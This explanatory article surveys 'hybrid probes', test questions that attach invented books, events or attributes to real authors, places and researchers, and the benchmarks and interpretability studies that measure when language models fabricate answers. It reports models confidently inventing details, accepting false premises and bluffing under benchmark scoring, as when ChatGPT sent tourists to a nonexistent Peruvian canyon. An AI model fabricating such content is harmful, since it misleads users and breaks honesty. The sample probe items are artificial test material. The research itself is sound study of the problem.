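# Hybrid probes: testing language models with real entities and invented works or attributes

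## What a hybrid probe is and how it differs from a wholly invented one

A hybrid probe is a test question that attaches something invented to something real. It might ask about an invented novel by a real novelist, an invented event in a real city, an invented article of a real statute or an invented feature of a real software library. Researchers put such questions to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to see whether a model will point out the invention or describe it as though it were real. In a wholly invented probe, the author is made up as well as the book. Both kinds of probe are used to measure how often a model makes things up, but they make different demands, and a model that does well on one may not do well on the other.

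### One question in four versions

In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed a summer reading list that credited real authors with books they had not written. An AI system had generated part of it, according to 404 Media's *Chicago Sun-Times Prints AI-Generated Summer Reading List With Books That Don't Exist*. One entry was *The Rainmakers* by Percival Everett, supposedly about a near-future American West where artificial rain is a luxury. Everett, whose *James* won the 2025 Pulitzer Prize for fiction, never wrote *The Rainmakers*, according to the Whitesboro News-Record's *12 summer reads that actually exist*. A few entries were real books credited to the right authors, such as Ray Bradbury's *Dandelion Wine*, which is among the titles in Canton Public Library's *What to Do with Fake Book Recommendations?*

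With those titles, and one made-up novelist, the same question can take four forms:

1. What happens in the last chapter of Percival Everett's novel *James*?
2. What happens in the last chapter of Percival Everett's novel *The Rainmakers*?
3. What happens in the last chapter of Percival Everett's novel *Dandelion Wine*?
4. What happens in the last chapter of Oswin Tarrabeck's novel *The Unlit Harbours*?

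The ordinary question about *James* is a control. If a model declines to answer it, the model may be declining every question, and its refusal to answer about *The Rainmakers* would then be little evidence that it recognized the title as invented.

The question about *The Rainmakers* is the hybrid probe. Everett is its anchor, the real entity the question names, and the novel is its invented part. In a hybrid probe the questioner supplies the false title to see how the model responds, unlike on the reading list, where the AI system supplied it.

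A question that attributes *Dandelion Wine* to Everett is a mismatched pair, because the author and the book are both real and only the link between them is false. A model can accurately describe the ending of Bradbury's book and still leave the wrong attribution uncorrected. This is a different failure from making up a novel, and a test that pools the two won't show which one occurred.

Tarrabeck and his novel make a wholly invented probe: neither exists, and nothing in the question points to any particular real person or work.

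These categories are less tidy than the example suggests. Some "invented" books on the reading list share titles with real ones. The list attributed *Hurricane Season* to Brit Bennett, but Fernanda Melchor wrote a novel with that title. Anyone who used that entry as a hybrid probe would accidentally create a mismatched pair, in which a real author is credited with someone else's real book. Wholly invented probes can also contain real details. *The Drill-Down and Fabricate Test (DDFT)* (2025), which slips false claims into a conversation, includes a non-existent "Professor Eleanor Vance of the Zurich Institute for Theoretical Biology". The professor and institute are invented, but the reference to Zurich weakly ties the item to a real place. Famous fiction also needs its own category. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) separates "known fiction" from invented entities,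 which makes sense because a model's training data contains a great deal about Sherlock Holmes and nothing about the invented Oswin Tarrabeck.

Existing question sets do not always make these distinctions. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) describes three parts of UnknownBench. One uses relations that do not hold between entities, which is close to the mismatched pair. Another uses concepts with made-up names, which is close to the wholly invented probe. A third replaces random nouns in ordinary questions with non-existent concepts, so some of its items will be hybrids, depending on which real names remain.

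### How a model answers from memory

A language model without a search tool answers from what it learned in training. The first stage, pretraining, adjusts billions of numbers inside the model so that it can predict the next word across a huge body of text. The model's knowledge of *James* consists of the numbers that make suitable words likely after a question about *James*, not of entries in a table of facts. The model can also combine things it has learned. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude names the capital of the state that contains Dallas by linking Dallas to Texas and Texas to Austin.

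A language model generates text the same way when it has nothing to recall. Pretraining text isn't labelled true or false, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) stresses, so the model learns what fluent text looks like and only indirectly what is true. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns, but a person's birthday can't be worked out from a pattern. When asked how *The Rainmakers* ends, a model can draw on how novels end, how reviewers summarise them and what Everett tends to write about, and its answer can read as well as a summary of a real book. Specific content like this, about something that does not exist or that the model knows nothing about, is fabrication, which many papers call hallucination.

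Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give the argument a mathematical form. They imagine using the model as a classifier that sorts plausible statements into valid ones and errors, and they show that

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta .$$

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, and err~iiv~ is the classifier's error rate on an even mix of valid statements and random errors. The fraction compares the number of valid statements with the number of possible errors. For birthdays it is tiny, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures how poorly calibrated the model's probabilities are, and Kalai and colleagues argue it is small after pretraining. So where a model cannot tell valid statements from errors, it must produce errors. If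 a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

The birthdays in that example are real but rarely appear in training data, and a novel that nobody wrote doesn't appear there at all. The basic difficulty of every probe with an invented part is that a model can have trouble telling an obscure book from one that doesn't exist. Failure to recall a book is weak evidence that it doesn't exist, and weaker still when the author is prolific.

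After pretraining, developers train the model to behave as an assistant, which includes teaching it not to answer when it does not know the answer. A reply that declines to supply the requested detail is an abstention, whether or not it also says that the premise is false. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives "Don't know", "Insufficient evidence" and "Beyond my knowledge" as typical openings.

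Other pressures work against the lesson. Most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so models are, as Kalai and colleagues put it, always in "test-taking" mode, like students who bluff on an exam because a blank earns nothing. Bluffing cannot earn a point on a hybrid probe, because *The Rainmakers* has no last chapter to guess correctly, but a habit formed on answerable questions may well carry over to unanswerable ones. Another pressure, listed in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), is that the people whose ratings shape an assistant prefer replies that agree with them. Someone who asks about *The Rainmakers* appears to believe it exists, so an agreeable reply would treat it as real.

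Anthropic reports that Claude declines to answer by default, and that internal activity marking a name as known, called a familiarity signal, can switch this default off. (Researchers often measure how well such a signal separates two groups with AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect.) A wholly invented probe should not trigger the signal. A hybrid probe combines a real name that may well trigger it with an invented title that should not, and it is not obvious which will determine the reply. A high rate of fabrication on hybrid probes does not show that the real name caused it. Testing that requires a matched experiment that asks the same question with and without the real name.

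### Presupposition and the King of France

The false title in the question carries what linguists call a presupposition, which is information that a speaker takes for granted instead of asserting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) lists names and phrases of the form "the so-and-so" among the expressions that carry presuppositions. For example, someone who mentions the Prime Minister of Trinidad and Tobago takes for granted that the country has one. Presuppositions remain when a statement becomes a question. Someone who asks "Is it the knave that stole the tarts?" leaves the knave's guilt open but still assumes that there is a knave, that there were tarts and that somebody stole them. If a presupposition is untrue, the question has a false premise.

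Wholly invented and hybrid probes both contain false premises. A question about Tarrabeck's novel assumes that Tarrabeck exists, while one about Everett's *The Rainmakers* assumes that Everett, who is a real person, wrote a book by that name. A model can catch the false premise about Tarrabeck because it has no record of the name. To catch the one about Everett, it needs something closer to knowledge of what Everett has and has not written.

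The best-known example in philosophy has the hybrid structure. Russell (1905), in *On Denoting*, discussed "the present King of France", a phrase that attaches an empty role to a real country. On his analysis "The King of France is bald" bundles three claims: that France has a king, that it has only one, and that he is bald. In symbols,

$$\exists x\,[Kx \wedge \forall y\,(Ky \rightarrow y = x) \wedge Bx].$$

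France has no king, so "The King of France is bald" is false. Russell noticed that this seems to be a problem for logic, since the king would not be on a list of all the bald things or on a list of all the things that are not bald. He resolved this by separating two readings of "The King of France is not bald". It can mean that there is a king of France and he has hair, which is false, or that there is no bald king of France, which is true.

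Strawson (1950), in *On referring*, rejected the analysis. He held that the speaker presupposes that France has a king rather than stating it, and that when the presupposition fails, the speaker has said nothing true or false. Cohen (2008), in the lecture notes *Strawson*, explains that a sentence has to pick something out and then say something about it, and that if it fails to do the first, it does not do the second.

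The dispute affects how replies should be graded. On Russell's account, a bare "No" can be a true answer to the yes-or-no probe "Did *The Rainmakers* win Percival Everett a prize?" Strawson would say the question does not arise, because the novel does not exist. A bare "No" fails to point this out and leaves the reader believing the novel is real. A grader who wants to know whether the model noticed the invention should probably side with Strawson, or else ask what happens in the novel, since "No" cannot answer that question.

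Strawson later softened his position. He thought it natural enough to call "The exhibition was visited yesterday by the king of France" plainly false, because the sentence is about the exhibition and the king is incidental. An invented novel can likewise be the topic of a question or a passing detail in a question about its author, and a model may find the invention harder to catch in one wording than in the other.

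Human listeners accept many presuppositions that are new to them. If a speaker mentions "Fred's sister" to people who did not know that Fred had one, they simply assume that he does. Linguists call this accommodation. It works when the new information is unremarkable and the listener can link it to something already known. A bare name is hard to accommodate, and a phrase with what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "anchors into the common ground" is generally easier. "Everett's novel *The Rainmakers*" meets both conditions, since novelists write novels and Everett is familiar, while "Oswin Tarrabeck" has no link to anything the listener knows. This suggests that hybrid probes might be harder than wholly invented ones, but the suggestion rests on a theory of human conversation. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) applies the term to models, sorting replies to political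 questions by whether they accommodate a false presupposition or reject it, but this does not show that models accommodate for the same reasons as human listeners.

### What a model can reply

A model can respond to the question about *The Rainmakers* in five main ways:

- It can reject the invented part: Everett has published no novel with that title. This is premise rejection, which also covers a reply that calls a stated link false, as when a model answers that Bradbury wrote *Dandelion Wine*.
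- It can abstain, and say that it has no information about the book.
- It can turn to a real work by the same author, and talk about *James*.
- It can wrongly deny that the anchor exists, and say that there is no novelist called Percival Everett.
- It can fabricate a last chapter.

*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) holds that a model asked about something that does not exist should abstain or correct the premise. Correcting the premise is more informative, because a user who is told "I don't know how it ends" may still go looking for the book. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of what models know about real entities, recommends "constructive abstention", in which the model also suggests where the user might find reliable information. For an invented novel, the model could suggest a publisher's list of Everett's books, which would let the user discover that the novel is not on it.

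Turning to a real work may be the best reply or one of the worst, depending on whether the model says that the invented work doesn't exist. "Everett has no novel called *The Rainmakers*; perhaps you mean *James*" corrects the user and points them to a real book. A summary of *James* under the title *The Rainmakers* is a false answer, but a grader who checks only whether the details are real will miss the error.

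A wholly invented probe cannot reveal wrongful denial, because a model that denies Tarrabeck exists is right. With a hybrid probe, a model may reject the real author along with the invented book, as some models have done with real judges and real court cases. Efforts to stop models from accepting false premises can make this error more likely. *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) traces it to fact-checking steps that reject whatever they cannot verify, including true presuppositions. A model that rejected every unfamiliar title would be right about *The Rainmakers* but wrong about any real novel that its training text barely mentions, so a fair test needs obscure real books as well as famous ones among its controls.

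### Open and closed inventories

A model should reject an invented part more confidently when the real parts form a closed inventory, meaning a set that can be listed in full. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation has 99 articles, so anyone can show by counting that a question about Article 112 has a false premise. A model that can recall that total can reject the question without having seen a statement that Article 112 doesn't exist.

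Any list of Percival Everett's writings may be incomplete. Besides novels, he has written stories, poems and essays, perhaps including pieces in small magazines that no catalogue records. A model could have a good list of his novels and still be unable to rule out a short story called "The Rainmakers". For a probe about such a story, "I know of no such work" is arguably a better reply than "no such work exists", and a grading scheme that gives credit only for denial would reward overconfidence.

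The people who write the probes face the same problem. *The Drill-Down and Fabricate Test (DDFT)* had its authors review every invented item and search Google Scholar for it. This is a reasonable precaution, but an empty search doesn't prove that the item doesn't exist. Even an item correctly identified as invented can become real later. A legislature can add an article to a statute, and if Everett ever publishes a novel called *The Rainmakers*, the hybrid probe will become an ordinary question about a book.

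## A real place with an invented event

Places and events also have no complete list, so a model cannot rule out an unfamiliar festival by going through the real ones. It has to recognise that it knows nothing about the festival and respond accordingly. How often models do this depends a good deal on what the question asks for, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of a real place name.

### Made-up halls and guessable answers

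In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked models about wholly invented subjects. Their test set, SyntHal, has 3,000 questions, 200 for each of 15 relations, such as that between a landmark and its country. One question is which country Tedoso Hall is in, and another is which constellation the star Bolo-03459 belongs to. The right reply is to decline, because Lu and colleagues designed the names to be unknown to any model. Models instead placed the hall in the United States and the star in Scorpius.

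Some relations drew many more of these answers than others. The explanation that Lu and colleagues propose starts from the way a model represents a name internally, as a vector, which is a long list of numbers. For some relations, a single recipe turns the vector of any subject into something close to the vector of the right answer:

$$\hat{\mathbf{o}} = W_r\,\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{b}_r .$$

Here **s** is the vector for a landmark such as the Eiffel Tower, and **ô** is the predicted vector for its country. The matrix W~r~ and the vector **b**~r~ depend only on the relation, so they are the same for every landmark. The more accurately a formula of this kind predicts the country, the more linear the relation is.

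To put a number on this, Lu and colleagues fitted the recipe to three-quarters of a set of real pairs and tried it on the remaining quarter, E. Their score is

$$\Delta\cos = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{i \in E}\left(\text{after}_i - \text{before}_i\right).$$

Both terms are cosines with the vector of the right answer. For each pair, "before" uses the subject's own vector, and "after" uses the recipe's prediction. A cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If a landmark's own vector has a cosine of 0.1 with the vector for its country, and the recipe raises that to 0.9, the pair contributes 0.8 to the average. In the paper's examples, the relation between landmarks and countries scores 0.94, and the one between companies and chief executives scores 0.62.

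A linear formula that gives the country of every real landmark also gives a result for an invented one. Applied to the vector for Tedoso Hall, it produces something close to a country, which the model can then state as the answer. No such formula leads from a company to its chief executive. The model has to retrieve the particular person, and when there is nobody to retrieve, it may be more likely to decline. The results fit this idea. In four models of seven or eight billion parameters, the correlation between a relation's linearity and its rate of fabrication ranged from 0.58 to 0.84. Squaring those figures suggests that linearity accounts for between about a third and 70% of the variation among relations. Lu and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.90 in a model of 24 billion parameters and 0.58 in one of 123 billion.

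They stress that this is not evidence of cause, because they did not disable the recipe inside a model and test whether the fabrications stopped. A simpler explanation may account for part of the pattern: there are only 88 constellations and about 200 countries, so a model can always make a plausible guess, whereas the possible names of chief executives are practically unlimited. Their checks suggest that linearity predicts something beyond this, but they could not fully separate the two explanations. A model can also fabricate an answer when linearity is low, as when one named "Golan Vekstein" as the head of the non-existent Dalete Systems. The models were also told to answer in a single short phrase, which left little room to explain that a hall does not exist.

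SyntHal contains no real anchors, so it cannot measure the effect of a real place name, but it does show that a fair comparison has to ask about the same relation each time. If researchers asked which country an invented hall is in and who founded an invented festival in Melbourne, models might fabricate more often about the hall simply because countries are easier to guess than founders.

### Festivals made from spare parts

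In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) built a much larger set of about 36,900 invented technical terms and 25,500 invented named entities, most of them events. They made the entities by recombining parts of real names. A name such as Geneva International Music Competition has a common part, "International Music Competition", and a distinctive part, "Geneva". Their program collected two- and three-word sequences that recur within a category, such as "Battle for" among historical events, and attached rarer words from the same category, such as "Wagner", to form names like "Battle for Wagner".

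The program then searched for each new name in Dolma, a collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, books, academic papers and other sources. It looked for exact matches in four styles of capitalisation and discarded any name it found. This is a much wider search than most test designers attempt, but like every search in an open inventory, it can miss real festivals. A small festival may not appear in Dolma, and the collection stops in 2023, so a festival founded since then would pass as invented. Jung and Gonen acknowledge both problems.

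The benchmark labels all these items "non-existent", but many are hybrids that include a real name. The Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival and the London Runway International Auto Fashion Show name real cities, and the "Delta Air train crash" names a real airline. "Polish Amarante municipal election" mismatches two real places, since Amarante is a town in Portugal. Others, such as a conference called Methods in Intelligent Human, don't refer to any particular real entity. The benchmark has both kinds because a program made the items by recombining real names, which preserves many of the cities and companies in them.

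Jung and Gonen do not compare items that have anchors with items that lack them, so their overall rates cannot show whether an anchor matters. They do break down results by category. Election names usually include a place, and festival names often do. On questions about where an event happened, three of the six models tested on the whole benchmark fabricated least about elections and most about festivals, out of all the entity categories. Elections and festivals differ in too many other ways for either result to count as evidence for or against an effect of anchors.

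The recombined names also vary in quality. Two fluent English speakers rated a sample and found the invented entities significantly vaguer than obscure real ones, at 2.64 against 3.62 on a five-point scale. A model may easily flag "triathlon at the Shooting Championships" as doubtful because the phrase is odd. A carefully written hybrid probe would not contain that clue.

### Asking whether it exists and asking where it was

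For each item, Jung and Gonen asked whether the thing exists, what it is, when it happened and where. The last three questions, such as "Where did the Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival take place?", presuppose that it exists. They used another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to classify whether each reply abstained, and its labels agreed with those of human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another. The table gives the percentage of replies that did not abstain for a subset of 1,200 invented entities.

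| Model | Does it exist? | What is it? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B, low effort | 4.68 | 61.51 | 56.18 | 80.39 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.50 | 85.99 | 77.33 | 85.17 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.00 | 15.92 | 11.75 | 18.59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.33 | 28.59 | 33.25 | 36.17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.41 | 7.92 | 1.33 | 3.67 |

These models date from 2024 and 2025 and newer ones have overtaken them, so the differences between columns are more informative than the absolute rates. GPT-OSS 20B, an OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers, has the widest gap. At its low effort setting, it accepted 4.68% of the entities when asked whether they exist and 80.39% when asked where they took place. Both columns cover the same entities, so for at least three-quarters of them, the model must have answered the existence question correctly but invented a location in reply to the other question.

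This is hard to reconcile with the idea that models fabricate only because they cannot tell an invented event from a real one. GPT-OSS 20B seems able to judge correctly whether most of these events are real when asked, but it still supplies a location when asked for one. If Anthropic's account of refusal is right, something about a request for a location must stop the model from declining, which is its default, but Jung and Gonen did not look inside the models to find out what.

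A low rate on the existence question does not prove knowledge, however. Some wordings hint at the answer, such as one that asks whether an event "has actually happened", and a model that answered "no" every time would score 0%. Jung and Gonen tested eight models on real things as a control and found that the models that declined most often on invented things, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B, also tended to decline more often on real ones. GPT-OSS 20B was not among the eight, so its low rate of 4.68% may partly reflect a tendency to say no.

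The gap is not universal. Llama 3.1 8B fabricated less often about dates and places than about existence, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rates in the four columns are close together. Larger size did not help. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 gave a location for 36.16% of the invented entities, about ten times the rate of the 8-billion-parameter version. More reasoning may have helped GPT-OSS 20B, whose rate on locations fell to 67.53% at medium effort, but that figure covers only the questions it finished, and it ran out of space before answering almost half of the location questions at that setting.

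Questions about location are also harder to interpret when the anchor is a place, because the name can contain the answer. A model that has never heard of the Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival can still reply "Melbourne". Jung and Gonen's scoring would count this as a fabrication if the model expressed no doubt, and the model does treat the festival as real. But this is a milder failure than inventing a venue and a founding director, and it requires no false memory. The name does not explain all such answers, since GPT-OSS 20B also gave a place of origin or discovery for 72.68% of the invented technical terms, and a term such as "pericline circuit" contains no place. Hybrid probes would be safer if they asked for something the anchor does not give away, such as who won the festival's top prize.

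### Declining the detail but accepting the event

A model can also decline to give a location but still treat the invented event as real. Jung and Gonen sorted abstentions into five kinds. In four of them, the model expresses uncertainty, suggests that the user meant something else, asks for context, or breaks the name into parts and guesses at its meaning. In the fifth, which they call "presume", the model does not give the detail but replies as though the thing exists.

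Presuming is more common with well-known things because a model may decline a question that doesn't fit them, even when it has no doubt about the thing itself. If someone asks where Easter takes place, for example, a sensible reply is that Easter has no single location. The same reply about the Octave of Florian, an invented holiday from the benchmark, would be a mistake because it would imply that the holiday is real. The scoring would still count it as an abstention. The rates in the table therefore leave out some replies that accept a false premise, and a test of hybrid probes meant to measure premise rejection needs to score it separately.

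Models abstained on invented things in much the same mix of ways as on obscure real ones. Across 64 combinations of model, question and type of item, the abstention rate on invented things also correlated at 0.76 with the rate on rare real things, but at only 0.32 with the rate on common ones. This supports the idea that models treat an event that never happened much like one that hardly anybody wrote about.

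An abstention can also contain new fabrications. Jung and Gonen examined 64 abstentions and found that 23 made specific claims about related things, and 11 of those 23 contained something false. The replies about the "Delta Air train crash" show how an anchor can supply material for fabrication. Gemma 3 12B simply placed the crash in North Tarrytown, New York. Mistral 7B called it "not a widely known aviation incident", then described a Delta shuttle train colliding at Los Angeles International Airport in November 2017. Qwen 3 8B expressed doubt about the event, then mentioned a Delta plane grounded by a train derailment near the airport in Atlanta, where Delta has its headquarters. An entirely invented name would have given these models less to build on, although three replies to one probe are only an illustration.

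### Travellers who went to look

Outside the laboratory, people tend to ask for details because they plan to visit. The BBC reported on two tourists in Peru who were heading for the "Sacred Canyon of Humantay", which does not exist. ChatGPT had described it in detail, according to Which?'s *AI can help plan a cheaper holiday*. ZME Science's *Why Trusting AI to Plan Your Vacation Could Be a Total Disaster* quotes what a guide, Gongora Meza, told the BBC. The tourists showed Gongora Meza a screenshot that was confidently written and full of vivid adjectives. They had already spent nearly $160 on getting to a rural road without a guide. Gongora Meza warned that such mistakes are dangerous in Peru, where a traveller can end up at 4,000 metres with little oxygen and no phone signal.

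Gongora Meza also explained that the name combines two real places that have nothing to do with the description. Jung and Gonen's program makes its festivals in much the same way. In Peru, though, the AI tool apparently produced the false name itself, as with the summer reading list.

Jurilovca, a Romanian village in the Danube Delta, has held a fish soup festival since 2009, but nobody organised one in 2026. *Sute de oameni au ajuns în Jurilovca pentru un festival* (Tescan, 2026) reports that more than ten coaches of visitors arrived anyway on the first weekend of September. Several visitors told the mayor that they had confirmed the festival with ChatGPT. The mayor then asked ChatGPT himself and got the answer that the festival was on that weekend. The village and the festival are both real, so the premise was false only about the 2026 edition.

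ChatGPT may not have invented the festival. Népszava's *Bekamuzott a ChatGPT egy halászléfesztivált Dobrudzsában, tömegek utaztak oda hiába* (2026) reports that travel agencies had been advertising it since early summer, on various dates and without asking the village council, and suggests that their blunder probably misled the AI. Jung and Gonen noticed that chatbots with web search, the usual remedy, often do better on invented names, probably because the search finds nothing. A search for the Jurilovca festival could have found advertisements. AI tools can also create false pages. *How an AI-generated travel website sent tourists to a non-existent hot spring* (Saueurs, 2026) describes how a tour operator in Tasmania published an AI-generated article that sent visitors to hot springs that do not exist.

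None of these cases shows that a real place name made an AI tool more likely to invent something. Stories like these almost have to involve real places, because a tourist cannot travel to a country that does not exist.

### Mixed names, generated names and familiar cities

If real fragments make an invented name more convincing, models should accept names mixed from real parts more often than names made up from scratch. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) appears to offer that comparison. Its MixedEntities subtask swaps words between real names to produce animals, plants, bacteria and medicines that do not exist, such as an animal called *Penapis lusitanica*. In its GeneratedEntities subtask, language models brainstorm names for businesses, events and products, such as a bookstore in Hong Kong called Storyhouse. Both subtasks measure the false acceptance rate, the percentage of replies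 that treat the thing as real.

In Bang and colleagues' table, all 13 models falsely accepted mixed names more often than generated ones. GPT-4o accepted 65.89% of the mixed names and 18.74% of the generated ones, and even Llama 3.1 405B, the most cautious of the 13, accepted 11.48% and 2.28%, respectively. The paper's prose describes false acceptance as generally higher for the generated names, but the table is the better guide because it gives the actual figures.

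The gap is large, but it does not show that real fragments caused it, because the two subtasks ask about different subjects. Bang and colleagues also break down the mixed names by subject, and two of those subjects are enough to show the problem:

| Model | All mixed names | Mixed: medicines | Mixed: bacteria | Generated names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.89 | 21.83 | 91.42 | 18.74 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 60.49 | 10.83 | 93.62 | 13.40 |
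| Llama 3.1 405B | 11.48 | 9.23 | 11.80 | 2.28 |
| Mistral 7B | 94.74 | 90.30 | 96.73 | 77.98 |

The same mixing method produced the medicines and the bacteria, yet GPT-4o accepted the bacteria four times as often. It did almost as well on medicines as on the generated names, and Claude 3 Sonnet did slightly better. Developers may train models to be careful about drugs. Gemma 2, a Google model, refused to discuss any medicine, real or not, and so scored zero. Latin names make it easier to give a bland answer. Asked about *Koponeniella brandegeei*, a Claude model replied that it was a flowering plant native to Mexico and gave its genus as *Koponeniella*, which is just the first half of the name. The model added, "That's about all the factual information I can confidently provide".

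The subtasks also don't match the distinction between hybrid and wholly invented probes. Of every 650 generated items, 300 are businesses linked to real cities and 300 are events linked to real countries, so most of that subtask seems to consist of hybrid probes. The mixed names contain real words, but *Penapis lusitanica* doesn't name a city, person or company. The table shows models being more careful with the generated items, but it can't show that real places are the cause, because the subtasks also cover different kinds of things, such as bookstores and bacteria.

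In a smaller analysis in *HalluLens*, Bang and colleagues sorted the cities and countries into three groups by how often their names occur in a large collection of books, and compared false acceptance across the groups. False acceptance was highest in the middle group. (One sentence in the paper has "lowest", but the explanation after it and the appendix both fit "highest".) Their explanation is that a model can detect that it lacks information about an obscure place, and has enough information about a famous one to detect an invention, but is uncertain about places in between.

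The explanation is plausible for events, since a model that knows a country's history well might notice that an invented natural disaster is missing from it. It is less convincing for shops, because even a city as famous as Hong Kong has no fixed list of bookstores, and general knowledge about the city can't rule out one called Storyhouse. A model might instead have learned to be wary of requests about small businesses in big cities. The invented names might also differ in quality from group to group, because language models brainstormed new names for each place.

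Even so, *HalluLens* comes closer than the other studies to isolating the effect of a place name. SyntHal has no real places, and PhantomBench does not separate anchored items from unanchored ones. *HalluLens* varies how familiar the place is, and its result suggests that a more familiar anchor does not steadily raise or lower fabrication. But Bang and colleagues did not ask about Storyhouse without mentioning Hong Kong, so their figures cannot show whether naming a city makes a model more likely to treat the shop as real.

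## A real researcher with a paper they did not write

The studies of invented events and shops measured only models' replies, so they don't show what a familiar name does inside a model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence for people's names. It traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, responded to questions about four people. Claude declined to answer about two, answered correctly about the third and credited the fourth with a famous paper by somebody else. This case study is the basis for Anthropic's account of refusal by default.

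### Four names in Claude 3.5 Haiku

A single neuron in a language model usually takes part in many unrelated computations, so studying neurons one at a time explains little. Lindsey and colleagues built a substitute for part of Claude out of 30 million "features", each of which is active on a narrower range of text than a neuron and is easier to describe. Some respond to Michael Jordan and others to sport in general. For each prompt, they traced which features raised or lowered the activity of which others. The substitute only approximates Claude, so each traced path is a hypothesis. They tested these hypotheses by changing the activity of the same features in Claude itself.

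Lindsey and colleagues began with Michael Batkin, a name unfamiliar to Claude. When a user asked which sport Batkin plays, Claude apologised and said it could not find a definitive record of a sports figure with that name. When they ran Claude as a plain text predictor, without the conversation format, it completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". Pretraining encourages such guesses, and later training as an assistant taught Claude to decline.

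Features related to sport still push Claude towards naming one in the conversation, but a competing mechanism overrides them. It has four steps:

1. Features that are active in conversations generally switch on a group of "can't answer" features, so declining is the default. The "can't answer" features are also active when Claude corrects a user's premise.
2. "Unknown name" features, which seem to switch on whenever a name appears, strengthen the push to decline.
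3. If the model recognises the name, "known entity" and "known answer" features become active and suppress both of the other groups.
4. With the push to decline out of the way, Claude answers from memory if it can and otherwise makes a plausible guess.

Claude declines to answer about Batkin because the name does not trigger the third step. Michael Jordan's name does trigger it, and Claude answers "Basketball". This fits earlier work by Ferrando and colleagues, who used a related method to find features for known and unknown entities.

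Lindsey and colleagues then asked Claude to name one paper by Josh Batson, one of their co-authors. Claude replied that it could not confidently name one, and the "known answer" features were inactive, as they should be for an unfamiliar name. Batson has written papers, so the refusal reflects a gap in Claude's memory. Claude would presumably have declined in much the same way if Batson had been invented.

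Andrej Karpathy is a much better-known AI researcher. When asked for one of his papers, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton wrote. Several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features from the Jordan prompt were active, though more weakly, and suppressed the features that would have made Claude decline. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude recognised Karpathy's name without knowing the answer. Once it had started to answer, a well-known deep learning paper was a reasonable guess for a researcher in that field.

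### Switching refusal off and on

Lindsey and colleagues changed the features directly and saw most of the effects this account predicts. When they boosted the "known answer" features on the Batkin prompt, Claude named an apparently random sport, in one case chess. The same change on the Batson prompt made Claude fabricate an answer, and a stronger boost had a stronger effect. Suppressing these features on the Jordan prompt sometimes made Claude reply with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". Suppressing them substantially on the Karpathy prompt raised the activity of the "can't answer" features and eventually made Claude decline.

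Switching on the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Claude decline the question about Michael Jordan, which does not fit the proposed mechanism. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal activity to have interesting effects. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. They also report that their method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published cases are successes. The Karpathy error is one reply about one person, so it shows one way recognition can cause fabrication, but not how often this happens.

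A forum post, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, describes a small independent test on a Google model. Boosting features tied to Jordan on the Batkin sentence made "basketball" the most likely next word, raising its probability from 3.4% to 12.5%. This is weaker support than it may seem, because features specific to Jordan carry information about basketball as well as recognition, and the model was completing a sentence, so there was no refusal to switch off. The effect was also small compared with the 72.8% probability the post reports for "basketball" after Jordan's own name.

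Other models may not decline by default at all. Nguyen and colleagues studied ten open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, using the scores that a model gives to each possible next word just before it replies. They subtract the highest score for a word that would begin an abstention from the highest score for any other word:

$$\Delta(x) = \max_{t \in \mathcal{C}} z_t(x) \;-\; \max_{t \in \mathcal{A}} z_t(x).$$

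Here z~t~(x) is the score for word t after prompt x, *A* is the set of words that begin abstentions, and *C* contains the rest. If Δ is positive, the model is about to answer. On average, Δ was zero or above for 27% of unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for one Qwen model to 41% for one Gemma model. The parts of the network that promote answering tended to act early, while those that promote abstention acted later and were often too weak to reverse the decision.

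That is nearly the reverse of the order in Claude, where the push to decline comes first and recognition removes it. Both findings could be true, since Nguyen and colleagues used different models and their questions mostly did not depend on whether a name was familiar. They found that a tenfold amplification of the parts that promote answering almost eliminated mistaken abstentions, while even a thousandfold amplification of the parts that promote abstention hardly reduced unsupported answers. Similarly, it was easier to make Claude answer about Batkin than decline about Jordan. If this asymmetry is general, the effect of a familiar name in a prompt could be hard to counteract.

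### When the user supplies the title

The Karpathy prompt is not a hybrid probe because it contains no false premise. Karpathy has written papers, and the user asks for any one of them. Claude itself introduced the error by naming a real paper that Karpathy did not write, so its answer has the form of a mismatched pair. A hybrid probe would give Claude an invented title and ask, for example, what method Karpathy used in it.

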